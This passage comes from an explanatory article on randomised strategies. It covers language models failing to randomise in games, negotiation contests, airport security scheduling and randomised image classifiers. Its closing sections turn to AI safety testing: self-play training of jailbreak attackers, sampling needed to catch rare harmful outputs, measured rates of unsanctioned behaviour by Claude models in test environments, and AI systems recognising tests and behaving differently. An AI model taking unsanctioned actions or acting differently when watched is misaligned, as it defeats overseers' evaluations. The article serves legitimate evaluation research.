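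The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the offer, even when the prompt told them that random play was an equilibrium. The three stronger models accepted it more often after this hint, at least against each other. Against weaker opponents, they often stopped randomising and exploited predictable play instead. This is sensible, so a low rate of randomising doesn't always indicate poor strategy. The study was small, with ten tournaments for each pair of models.

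### Where the habit comes from

Yang and Zhang suspect that models learn this behaviour from reinforcement learning on problems with one correct answer. If only the best answer earns a reward, training does not teach a model to sometimes give the second-best answer.

Jang and colleagues found evidence that a broader cause is instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. They compared models before and after this training, measuring error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had received a lot of extra training on text other than instructions, had an error of only 0.17.

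The researchers also followed another model, OLMo-2, through each stage of its training:

| Stage of training | Average error |
|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0.236 |
| After imitating example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 0.442 |

The last stage, the kind of training that Yang and Zhang suspect, did the least damage, and most of it had already happened by then. The stages built on one another, though, so the table doesn't show what each would have done alone. These comparisons also cover only fairly small models.

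Lekeas and Stamatopoulos offer a different kind of explanation for how a model plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. They found an internal signal in Llama-3-8B that pushes the model towards cooperation and seems to depend on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". The signal was present before instruction tuning. Strengthening or weakening it did not control the model's choices in matching pennies, so it doesn't explain why models fail to mix.

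### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to let ordinary software make the random choice. Foster recommends giving the model the right probabilities, if they are known, along with a random-number tool. Yang and Zhang report, without showing the data, that models produce the right distribution when users explicitly ask them to write code for it.

If nobody knows the right probabilities in advance, a developer could ask the model for the probability of each action instead of a single choice, then draw an action at random using those probabilities. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03 when it described a distribution instead of choosing one option at a time. But the prompt had already stated the distribution, so the model could answer mostly by repeating it.

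Their test with opinion surveys was harder, because GPT-4o had to estimate how Americans had answered. Its error was 0.22 when it described the whole distribution and 0.46 when it answered as one simulated person at a time. Foster didn't test this approach in the game, but it looks promising for models such as Gemma and Qwen, which worked out the correct mix in all the sampled replies and then didn't use it.

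Jang and colleagues also varied the wording of the survey questions and the order of the answers, which reduced the error by 21%. These variations are less useful against an opponent. At *k* = 2, shuffling the options would make a model that always picks the first option choose each action half the time, but all the randomness would come from the shuffling. At *k* = 8, the models chose Top as Row wherever it appeared in the list.

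A lasting solution may require different training. Jang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, rewarding a model for a whole group of answers, so that repeating the single best answer no longer earns the most.

### Many copies with the same habits

When many people or companies use the same model, an opponent can apply what it learns from one copy to the others. Foster measured how often two independent replies to the same prompt chose the same action. In equilibrium, two replies playing Row at *k* = 8 should agree half the time. Without the tool, they agreed 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. With the tool available, agreement fell to about 50% for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron, but it stayed at 98% for Gemma.

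People share habits too, as the 96% who chose Top in Goeree and Holt's experiment show. But nobody can rehearse against an exact copy of a human rival. With a language model, an opponent can download public weights, or pay for access to a commercial model, and ask it the same question thousands of times before the first real encounter, without warning the other side. Language models that negotiate for people, which the next section discusses, could face opponents who have prepared this way.

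Foster's one-off games don't show whether these habits carry over to other prompts, or whether opponents who adapt during play would discover them. Real users will give their models different instructions, and Foster's results show that even the letters used to name the actions can affect a model's choice. For example, when Nemotron answered immediately, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was named Z than when it was named W. Such differences would make one user's copy of a model less useful for predicting another's, unless both users rely on the same commercial product with the same built-in prompt.

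Before deploying a model, companies can check for shared habits by asking it to make the same decision many times. They need to examine each version of the prompt separately and, when the model can see its own history, look at the order of its choices. At *k* = 2, a check that combined all 12 prompt versions would have found nearly perfect mixing in models that almost always picked the first option listed.

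## Negotiation: coalition deals, Diplomacy and agent contests

Unlike the players in matching pennies, negotiators can all gain from a deal, but they still compete over how to divide the gain. When three negotiators decide by majority vote, no division is stable.

Suppose A, B and C have 100 coins to divide, and any two of them can impose a split. A and B first agree that A will take 60 and B will take 40.

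| Offer | A | B | C | Who prefers it to the previous split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B make a deal | 60 | 40 | 0 | |
| C makes B a better offer | 0 | 60 | 40 | B and C |
| A makes C a better offer | 40 | 0 | 60 | A and C |
| B makes A a better offer | 60 | 40 | 0 | A and B |

Three counteroffers bring them back to the first deal, and they could go on like this forever. No other starting split is stable either, because at least one party gets something, and the other two can take that share and divide it between themselves. Even if each has a third, A and B would both prefer 50. In game theory, the core is the set of splits that no group can improve on, and here it is empty.

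Which splits are stable depends on the voting rule. If all three parties have to agree, every split that uses up the 100 coins is stable, because nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The same is true when two people haggle over a price. If A has a veto but still needs one other vote, the only stable split gives A everything, because A can take any coins B has and share them with C, or take C's and share them with B.

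### How rules end the circle

Majority bargaining stops circling if the rules limit who can make offers and when. Suppose A, B and C get one proposal each, in that order, and all get nothing if the third fails. Suppose also that a party votes yes when it has nothing to lose. In the last round, C can claim all 100 coins. A therefore expects nothing from the last round and would vote for any proposal in the second, so B can claim all 100 there. C then expects nothing from the second round, so C votes for A's opening proposal, in which A keeps everything.

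*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) describes a three-round game with the same outcome. It also explains that a real proposer who is unsure of her own or the other players' reasoning might hedge by offering a partner more than the theory requires, or by offering something to everyone.

The circle can end without a deadline if delay shrinks the total. Suppose each party is equally likely to make the next proposal, as in Baron and Ferejohn's 1989 model, and every rejection shrinks the total by 10%. If the parties treat each other alike and ignore past offers, each expects a third of the 90 coins left after a rejection, which is 30. The proposer therefore offers 30 coins to one party and keeps 70. If the rules required unanimity, the proposer would have to offer 30 to each of the other two parties and keep only 40.

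The party left out would like to make a better offer, but it can't before the vote. The partner has no reason to wait for one, since it expects only 30 from the next round. Proposers also have to spread their offers evenly overall, because if they all favoured B, B would expect more from the next round and demand more for its vote.

When two parties bargain, the split depends on how much each loses from delay. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Rubinstein showed in 1982 that alternating offers have a unique equilibrium if delay makes a deal less valuable to the parties and their plans must remain optimal at every stage. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 coins, and each round of delay reduces a coin's value by 10% for one party and 20% for the other. The more patient party gets about 71 coins if it makes the first offer and about 64 if it doesn't.

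### Tournaments as games between programs

These calculations assume that everyone knows what the others want. Real negotiators usually don't, so researchers write programs that use rules of thumb to decide when to concede, and compare the programs in contests. The best-known contest is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began in 2010.

*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) analysed the 2011 contest. Pairs of programs had up to three minutes to exchange offers that each covered several issues, without knowing each other's preferences. Each program scored between 0 and 1 for a deal and 0 for no deal, and in some scenarios the value of a deal fell with time. The winner, HardHeaded, was a relatively simple program that made very small concessions to opponents who conceded steadily.

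The contest becomes a game if two people each choose one of the eight finalists to negotiate for them. The payoffs are the programs' average scores against each other. Baarslag and colleagues also ran each program against itself, because both people might choose the same one. They counted switching programs as an improvement only if the gain was statistically significant.

The game has no pure equilibrium. From every pair of programs, the most profitable switches lead to the same cycle involving the three programs below. Each entry is the average score of the program on the left.

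| | Against Agent K | Against Gahboninho | Against Nice Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent K** | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.793 |
| **Gahboninho** | 0.744 | 0.713 | 0.728 |
| **Nice Tit-for-Tat** | 0.683 | 0.716 | 0.634 |

Gahboninho is the best response to Agent K, Nice Tit-for-Tat is the best response to Gahboninho, and Agent K is the best response to Nice Tit-for-Tat. HardHeaded won the contest but isn't part of this cycle.

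Baarslag and colleagues did not analyze mixed equilibria, but their full payoff table has one in which both people choose Gahboninho about 97% of the time and Nice Tit-for-Tat the rest. The mix is so lopsided because, against Gahboninho, Nice Tit-for-Tat scores only 0.003 more than Gahboninho does. An opponent could therefore gain almost nothing from someone who always chose Gahboninho, so the cycle matters less in practice than the one in matching pennies.

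Some single scenarios also have larger conflicts than the averages show. In a scenario about energy, where the two sides' interests clashed strongly, two HardHeaded agents never reached a deal with each other. The best response to HardHeaded was Gahboninho, an agent that tests whether the other side adapts and becomes more flexible if the other side doesn't. The two-player game therefore has two pure equilibria, in which one person chooses HardHeaded and the other Gahboninho, and both would rather be the one with HardHeaded.

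In an invented example, two tough programs get nothing, two conceding programs get 0.65 each, and a tough program gets 0.80 against a conceding one, which gets 0.50. In the mixed equilibrium, each side chooses the tough program about 23% of the time. Negotiations break down in about 5% of meetings, and each side averages about 0.62, less than the 0.65 it would get if both always conceded.

Whether a pure equilibrium exists can also depend on how many people are choosing a program. *Improved EGT-based Robustness Analysis of Negotiation Strategies in Multi-agent Systems*, by Song, Hao and colleagues, studies six leading negotiation programs from 2010 to 2012. Each person chooses one program and receives its average score against the programs the others chose. The paper reports no pure equilibrium with two or six people. With ten, it reports one in which three people choose Gahboninho and seven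 choose AgentLG. With twenty, six choose Gahboninho and fourteen choose AgentLG.

Their payoff table helps to explain this. The two-person game has a mixed equilibrium in which each person chooses Gahboninho about 30% of the time and AgentLG about 70%. Ten people can reproduce those proportions without any of them randomising.

### Programs that learn between negotiations

In the 2011 contest, programs could not keep information about an opponent from one negotiation to the next. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) analysed a 2022 contest that allowed this. Nineteen programs negotiated with each opponent 50 times, with new issues and preferences each time. Overall, 18.4% of negotiations ended without a deal, ranging from 7% when the two sides' interests conflicted least to 32% when they conflicted most.

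Learning helped some programs considerably. One rose from 17th place to 3rd when it could use its records, although another did much worse. But when Renting treated the contest as a game between programs, a program that did not learn performed best.

The program MiCROAgent ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself and offers them in that order. It moves down the list only when the opponent makes a new offer, and otherwise repeats one of its own earlier offers. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as the next deal on its list.

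| | Against MiCROAgent | Against SuperAgent |
|---|---|---|
| **MiCROAgent** | 0.820 | 0.657 |
| **SuperAgent** | 0.607 | 0.767 |

Unlike the 2011 game, this one has pure equilibria, because MiCROAgent and SuperAgent are each the best response to themselves. Renting also found 21 mixed equilibria, all with lower payoffs than either pure one. The best of them, with 66% SuperAgent and 34% MiCROAgent, has a payoff of only 0.712 because the two sides often choose different programs that work badly together. If slightly more than 34% of opponents chose MiCROAgent, everyone would do better by choosing it too, so this mix would be unlikely to last.

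MiCROAgent came only tenth in Renting's tournament, which included many weaker programs that it failed to exploit or reach deals with. Rankings by average score assume that every opponent is equally common, while the equilibrium analysis assumes that people choose their programs perfectly. Renting doubts both assumptions. But simple rules have continued to do well. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) reports that cautious rules of thumb often outperformed complex opponent models in its supply-chain league.

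Renting also extended the tournament to 1,000 rounds to test whether the learners' results settle, averaging each program's score over 100 rounds at a time. Scores shifted noticeably until about round 400, then changed only slightly, though still enough to alter the ranking. This is evidence that performance becomes fairly steady, but strategies can keep changing while average scores stay the same, as they do in matching pennies.

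### Diplomacy and human conventions

The board game Diplomacy combines coalition building with the guessing in matching pennies. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate and then reveal their moves simultaneously. A player often needs a neighbour's help to take territory, but nothing forces the neighbour to keep a promise. If a defender has two cities to protect and only one spare army, an attacker who can predict which city the defender will protect takes the other.

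Self-play works well in two-player zero-sum games because an equilibrium policy protects its user against any opponent. An equilibrium policy offers no such protection in a seven-player game, where it may be good only if the other players follow the same equilibrium. MiCROAgent and SuperAgent show the problem on a small scale, as each does well with a copy of itself and worse with the other program. An agent that trains only with copies of itself can learn conventions that people don't share. It may expect support that no human would give, or miss a human's offer of peace.

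In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this with the kind of penalty used in Stratego, but with human play as the reference policy. They first trained a policy to imitate human moves. Their planning method then searched for moves with higher rewards while penalising departures from that policy. In the simplest version, as with the penalised language models described earlier, a move's probability is proportional to how often people would choose it, times $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where *Q* is the move's estimated value and λ is the strength of the penalty. If people choose one move 50% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, the unusual move must be worth about 4.6λ more for the agent to choose both equally often.

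Bakhtin and colleagues proved that their planning method is a no-regret learner if the penalty counts as part of the payoff. Outside zero-sum games, no-regret learning doesn't guarantee convergence to an equilibrium, as Shapley's game shows. They then added self-play, which improved the agent while producing a model of human play.

Two versions of the Diplodocus agent played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than anyone else who played more than two games, and they came first and third in an Elo ranking. This shows that the agents did well among a varied group of people, but not how much someone could gain by studying a fixed copy of Diplodocus to find its habits.

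The players in this tournament couldn't send messages, so they had to signal cooperation through their moves. Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, added a language model so that the program could negotiate in words. Later work, such as *DipLLM* (2025), fine-tunes a language model to choose the moves.

### Language models as negotiators

Researchers have since tested general-purpose language models, which can negotiate without training for a particular game. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a contest in which people submitted prompts with negotiating instructions for a model. Prompts that emphasised warmth did better. Prompts that emphasised dominance won more for their own side when there was a deal, but had no significant effect on other outcomes.

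This lesson may depend on which agents entered the contest. HardHeaded also won because its opponents adapted to it, and it would have scored badly against copies of itself. A payoff table of prompts, like the one for the ANAC programs, would show whether a warm prompt is still a good choice once everyone else switches to the best response to it.

Other researchers have built simulated markets. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) pairs a buyer model with a seller model to haggle over real consumer products. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) uses nine kinds of market, including one where either side may misrepresent the facts. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) lets many buyers and sellers negotiate over contracts with several terms.

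Agreement rates and prices from such simulations are hard to compare because they depend partly on how researchers design the simulations. *BazaarBench* (2026), for instance, builds a second-hand market from more than 20,000 eBay listings and gives each seller a minimum price of 86% to 97% of its asking price. A buyer can therefore save at most 3% to 14%, however well it bargains. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), which compares nine language models with conventional programs, a model forfeits a day's trading if it repeatedly takes more than 90 seconds to reply. A low agreement rate in that study could reflect slow hardware as well as poor negotiating.

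*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has models bargain over supplies when some relevant information is private. It compares their results with a theoretical equilibrium in which rational agents reach a deal within two rounds whenever both can gain. The study measures how often the models agree, how long they take, and how much of the possible gain they achieve before and after accounting for losses from delay. These measures help distinguish models that miss good deals from those that reach them too late.

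Multi-party experiments come closest to the 100-coin example. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) gives three representatives, all run by the same model, a choice between a plan and a fallback. One makes an opening offer, the other two make counteroffers at the same time, and the first then makes a final offer, which needs either a majority or all three votes to pass. The experiment records separately whether a plan would benefit everyone and whether the representatives vote for it, so it can detect a veto that hurts the side casting it. But offers can't cycle, because nobody can make a counteroffer to the final one.

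None of these experiments appears to have measured whether language models' strategies settle over repeated rounds. The nine models in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, for example, negotiated on 40 independent days. The closest to a test is *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), in which the same group of models plays a series of negotiations and can carry trust from one to the next. The group votes on each proposal until one gets enough votes to pass, and the number of rounds this takes is one measure of how well the group works together. A test of stability would also have to track whether the same coalitions keep forming and whether any model could gain by switching strategies.

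### Predictable enough to deal with

A player in a zero-sum game gains nothing by helping its opponent predict its moves, but a negotiator often benefits from being predictable, because others will cooperate only if they expect it to keep its side of a deal.

Suppose a Diplomacy player asks a neighbour to join an attack. If the neighbour joins and the player keeps its promise, both gain 3. If the player betrays the neighbour, the player gains 4 and the neighbour loses 3. If the neighbour stays out, neither gains anything. Once the neighbour has joined, the player gains more by betrayal, so in a one-off game the neighbour stays out.

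A player known to keep every promise would earn 3. One known to keep 60% of its promises would earn 3.4 on average, while its neighbour would still gain 0.6. But the neighbour would prefer a more reliable ally, so competition for allies favours players who keep their word. A player who keeps its word should still hide which of two cities it plans to attack, and choose between them at random if an opponent might guess.

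Language models tend to fail at choosing randomly, as the previous section showed. A developer could leave those choices to a random-number tool and have the model follow fixed rules about promises. Following human conventions, as Diplodocus did, can also make an agent understandable to potential allies, but it may preserve human habits that an opponent can exploit.

Predictability can even be an advantage in dividing the gains. If opponents can predict that HardHeaded won't concede, they have to give way to get a deal. This works only while most opponents adapt. MiCROAgent is just as easy to predict, but it answers concessions with concessions, and none of the other 18 programs did better against it than its own copy did. A program designed to beat it might do better, because MiCROAgent ignores the size of a concession. An opponent with many almost equally good deals could offer them one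 after another and get a real concession for each.

Baarslag and colleagues ignored mixed equilibria because they thought people would prefer a representative whose behaviour they could predict. The results of Song and colleagues suggest that a mixed equilibrium may be compatible with predictable representatives. If the equilibrium mix is 30% one program and 70% another, and clients are split in those proportions, each client can predict how its own program will behave, while an opponent facing an unknown client still faces the equilibrium mix. This works only if opponents can't tell which program they are facing. In the 2022 contest, programs had access to their opponents' names, and many used them to adapt to each opponent.

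## Security patrols and randomised defences

Unlike a negotiator, who can gain from being predictable, a guard usually can't. Suppose an airport has one patrol and two terminals. An attacker gains 4 from attacking the first terminal if it is unguarded, 1 from attacking the second if it is unguarded, and nothing from attacking a guarded terminal. The airport loses what the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum.

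If the patrol always guards the first terminal, the attacker goes to the second and gets 1. If the patrol always guards the second, the attacker goes to the first and gets 4. If the patrol instead guards the first terminal with probability *p*, the attacker expects 4(1 − *p*) there and *p* at the second. These are equal when *p* = 0.8, and the attacker then expects only 0.8 at either terminal.

A patrol that guards the second terminal every fifth day has the same frequencies, but anyone who knows the schedule can attack the first terminal on the fifth day and get 4. Choosing the day at random within each block of five only partly solves this, because a patrol that has spent the first four days of a block at the first terminal must spend the fifth at the second.

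The table shows what an attacker who knows the rule and sees where the patrol has been can expect.

| Rule | Attacker must strike on a set day (average) | Attacker can wait for the best day |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first terminal | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin every day | 2 | 2 |
| Guard the second terminal every fifth day | 1.6 | 4 |
| Guard it on one random day in each block of five | 1.2 | 4 |
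| Guard it with probability 0.2, drawn afresh every day | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When patrols have to travel, their current position also limits where they can go next. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025) presents an algorithm for patrols that randomise their next move while taking into account some of their earlier route.

### Committing to probabilities

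In a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game, the defender commits to a policy, and the attacker observes it and chooses a best response. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the day's draw. In the zero-sum example, the airport could publish the 80% figure without losing anything.

In other games, commitment can help the defender. Suppose the airport loses 10 if the first terminal is successfully attacked, although the attack is still worth only 4 to the attacker. If both sides choose at the same time, then in equilibrium the patrol guards the first terminal 80% of the time, the attacker targets it one time in eleven, and the airport loses about 0.91 on average. If the airport instead commits to guarding it 81% of the time, the second terminal becomes slightly more attractive, so the attacker always goes there and the airport's average loss falls to 0.81.

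The usual solution sets the probability at exactly 80% and assumes that an attacker with two equally good targets picks the one that hurts the airport less. The expected loss is then 0.8, but 2 if the attacker picks the other terminal. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proved that this weakness is typical. If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is almost certainly either a fixed choice or a mix that depends on how the attacker breaks ties. Zero-sum games are an exception.

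Guarding the first terminal 81% of the time breaks the tie, but if the attacker misjudges the two targets slightly, the airport's expected loss could still be 1.9. Guarding it ten times in eleven limits the expected loss to 0.91 whatever the attacker does, which may be worth a slightly higher loss when the attacker judges the targets correctly.

Attackers may also be unable to observe the probabilities accurately. Someone who watched the patrol for 20 days would typically misjudge an 80% frequency by about nine percentage points. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) discusses whether the leader–follower model is still appropriate in such cases, and gives an example where the model's solution is not an equilibrium of the game in which both sides choose simultaneously.

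### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport used to set up one checkpoint a day on the roads into the airport, according to Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. The checkpoint stayed in place all day, and its location followed a fixed sequence that eventually repeated, so an observer could learn where the next one would be.

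In August 2007 the police began to use ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), which Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) describe in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. ARMOR's payoffs reflect the likely damage from an attack on each road and the chance that a checkpoint there would catch the attacker. It allows for several types of attacker, such as smugglers and terrorists, and weights each type by its probability. It then calculates the best probabilities for the police to commit to and draws a schedule from them. Later that year the police also used it to assign dog teams to the eight terminals, a game with up to 784 possible assignments.

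In the model, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR did better than six assigned to terminals with equal probability. ARMOR's schedule is optimal in the model by construction, so the comparison mainly shows how large its advantage would be if the payoffs were right. Taylor and colleagues found that the schedules barely changed when they quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack. How attackers broke ties also made little difference, so the weakness Bulinski and colleagues identified was apparently minor here.

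In other tests, people played the attackers in a pirates-and-treasure game modelled on the airport, and were paid according to how well they did. ARMOR's schedules beat equal-probability schedules in every condition, whether participants could observe the defence perfectly or not at all. Real attackers may behave differently from paid participants.

Evidence from the airport itself is weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at checkpoints. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that seizures of firearms and drugs rose significantly after ARMOR arrived, and that the police kept using it for ten years. But a larger budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one, which would probably have increased seizures under any schedule. These figures also don't show how many people were planning an attack, or how many gave up because of the checkpoints.

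An absence of attacks would also be only weak evidence that the system worked. If an airport could expect one attack every 20 years, it would have a 61% chance of going a decade without one. A system that halved the risk would raise this to 78%.

Researchers can learn more from patrol trials where offences are common. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes trials on the Los Angeles Metro, including patrols against fare evasion, as the largest field evaluation of security games up to that time. In a 21-day fare-evasion experiment, game-theoretic schedules did significantly better than random schedules that officers supplemented with their knowledge of the current situation.

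Some recent work tests algorithms in simulation instead. *GUARD* (2025), for example, provides realistic security games for comparing them. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists successful deployments, but its main examples are still the Los Angeles airport, the US air marshals and the Coast Guard, all of which had adopted such systems by 2016.

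Many organisations make little use of randomness. Kantor and Roberts (2025), in *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*, surveyed security experts about stadiums and arenas. Most considered random extra bag checks important and feasible, but only 17% had experience of them. One security director said staff were supposed to choose lanes at random for extra screening but more often took them in turn.

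Random checks can also leave gaps. Kantor and Roberts describe a federal agency that recommended rechecking a random tenth of employees every year, thinking this would cover everyone in ten years. About 35% would not be picked in that time. Working through a shuffled list would reach everyone, but employees who had just been checked would know they would not be checked again until the next list began.

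### Randomised image classifiers

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat this as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to change the images.

They proved that the game has no pure equilibrium if the attacker is penalised even slightly for unnecessary changes. In a simplified version, the pictures lie along a line, with mostly cats on the left, mostly dogs on the right and the classifier's boundary in between. The attacker moves only the cats that are close enough to push across the boundary. This leaves no cats in the strip just left of the boundary, so if any dogs are there, the classifier should label the whole strip "dog". But moving the boundary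 puts different cats within reach, so the attacker should change its choices too.

If the attacker faces no penalty for unnecessary changes, there can be a pure equilibrium in which it pushes every picture as far as possible towards the other class. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both players can randomise. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) adds regularisation to the randomised game.

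Pinot and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed classifier, some randomised classifier does better. They built a defence that picks one of two classifiers at random for each image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they reported 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training, the usual method, which trains a classifier on manipulated images.

Later tests contradicted this result. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) showed that a common test attack was poorly suited to randomised classifiers and had made them look more robust than they were. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) reported that two separate studies had broken the defence of Pinot and colleagues. They then worked out exactly when choosing at random between two classifiers can help.

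Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each classifier fail. Let *s* be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but no single change fools both. On these images the attacker has to guess which classifier the defender will use, as in matching pennies. Randomising helps only if *s* is greater than the difference between $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. The best mix is then half and half, and the attacker succeeds on a share of images equal to

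$$\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2-s}{2}.$$

If each classifier fails on 50% of images and *s* is 20%, randomising reduces the failure rate to 40%. At best, when *s* is 50%, it halves the rate to 25%. In practice *s* is usually small, because a change that fools one classifier often fools another.

Pinot and colleagues' method produces a second classifier that the attacker can always fool. If the first fails on half the images, *s* can't exceed the difference between the two failure rates, so randomising can't help. Dbouk and Shanbhag's method trains classifiers with more similar failure rates. In their experiments, it was about as robust as adversarial training and the best fixed combinations of classifiers, but used much less computation.

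These failure rates are for a single attempt. If an attacker can resubmit the same image and the defender draws a new classifier each time, a 50% chance of success becomes 97% after five attempts.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that randomising can also discourage people from gaming a classifier, such as one that screens loan applications. But it warns that existing regulation may limit the use of randomised classifiers, which could give different decisions to two identical applicants.

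### Training attackers and defenders together

Developers can also train a language model to refuse harmful requests while training an attacker to find its weaknesses. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the defender did badly at first but improved steadily as the attacker's success rate fell. A defender trained against fixed attacks quickly reached nearly perfect scores but did worse on unfamiliar tests.

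Steadily improving scores don't prove that either policy has settled. The policies may be cycling, with the defender forgetting how to resist methods that the attacker has stopped using. Testing the latest defender against saved copies of earlier attackers would help detect this.

### How many tests are enough

Randomness also makes a policy harder to check for safety. If a policy takes a harmful action with probability *r* in each independent test, *n* tests will all miss it with probability $(1-r)^n$.

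| Rate of harmful action | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

If 0.01% of uses led to a harmful action, a million uses would still produce about 100 of them. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that drawing more answers to each prompt revealed more failures, with diminishing returns, and suggests that a moderate number of answers is often enough. But *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that for some prompts, harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Diminishing returns may only mean that the remaining failures are rare.

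The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed unsanctioned behaviour in none of 1,319 runs in one test environment and 53% of 2,498 runs in another, although confusion about the task may explain some of the cases. Claude Opus 4.5 showed none in 182 runs in a third environment, but a true rate of 1.6% would produce that result one time in twenty.

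Testers can find rare failures with fewer samples by drawing answers from a second model that is more likely to misbehave. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. If a harmful answer is a thousand times as likely from the second model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses this method, known as importance sampling. The method works poorly if the second model rarely produces the failures that matter most in the original.

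*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead breaks a rare event into more common steps. If about a tenth of prompts lead to fairly long answers, and a tenth of those lead to much longer ones, the probability of a much longer answer is about 1%. Repeating this can find events that direct sampling almost never would. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares such methods by how many model runs they need and how many different forms of the behaviour they find.

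In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small tests to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many prompts. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolate from how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

### When the policy keeps changing

These methods estimate the behaviour of a fixed policy. If a program keeps learning, tests of one version may be a poor guide to how the next will behave. Suppose a policy repeats a ten-week cycle, taking a harmful action 10% of the time in one week and never in the other nine. Its average rate is 1%, but 299 tests in a single randomly chosen week have a 90% chance of finding nothing. If testers spread the 299 tests evenly over the ten weeks, about 30 fall in the bad week, and the chance of missing the behaviour drops to about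 4%.

Spreading tests over time helps detect a cycle, but a developer who wants assurance before release needs to freeze the policy and retest it after every update. Limiting the size of each update can make older tests more useful. If an update can shift at most 0.1 percentage points of probability between actions, a 1% rate of harmful actions can rise to at most 1.1% after one update, but it could reach 11% after a hundred. Tracking how much the policy changes, as advertising platforms could do with bid multipliers, would show when old results no longer apply.

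### Seeds and limits on actions

A computer usually generates random choices from a starting number called a seed. The seed is of little use to investigators without the policy version, but if developers save both, along with the inputs, investigators can often reproduce a decision and check that nobody tampered with the draw. They can also rerun the same situation with thousands of other seeds to estimate how often the policy would have acted that way.

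Kantor and Roberts point out that such numbers are effectively random only while the seed stays private. In the airport example, an attacker who obtained the seed could predict every patrol and wait for a day when the first terminal was unguarded. The log therefore needs to stay secret at least until the schedule ends.

Limits on permitted actions can give a stronger guarantee than sampling. If separate software reliably blocks an action, that action has zero probability in every version of the policy. Kim and colleagues mention similar safeguards for AI systems, such as requiring human approval for critical actions or restricting access to sensitive tools. But developers can only block actions they have thought of, and a series of permitted actions may still cause harm.

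Restrictions on the schedule can also make a defence predictable. Pita and colleagues give an example in which ARMOR places two checkpoints among three locations, choosing A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15% of the time, and B and C 15% of the time. If an officer forbids a checkpoint at C, only A and B remain, and anyone who learns of the restriction knows where both checkpoints will be. ARMOR lets officers override its schedule because they may have urgent information, but warns them when they forbid a likely combination or force an unlikely one.

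Safety testers also have to decide where to assign a limited number of reviewers. Kim and colleagues propose using security games to divide them among areas such as coding, where an AI system's errors may be common but fairly minor, and medicine, where they may be rarer but more harmful. They also recommend random audits of the people who supply training data, so that nobody can predict which contributions will be checked. As at the airport, the payoffs are hard to estimate. Random timing is also less useful if an AI system can recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is one reason Kim and colleagues want monitoring to continue during real use.
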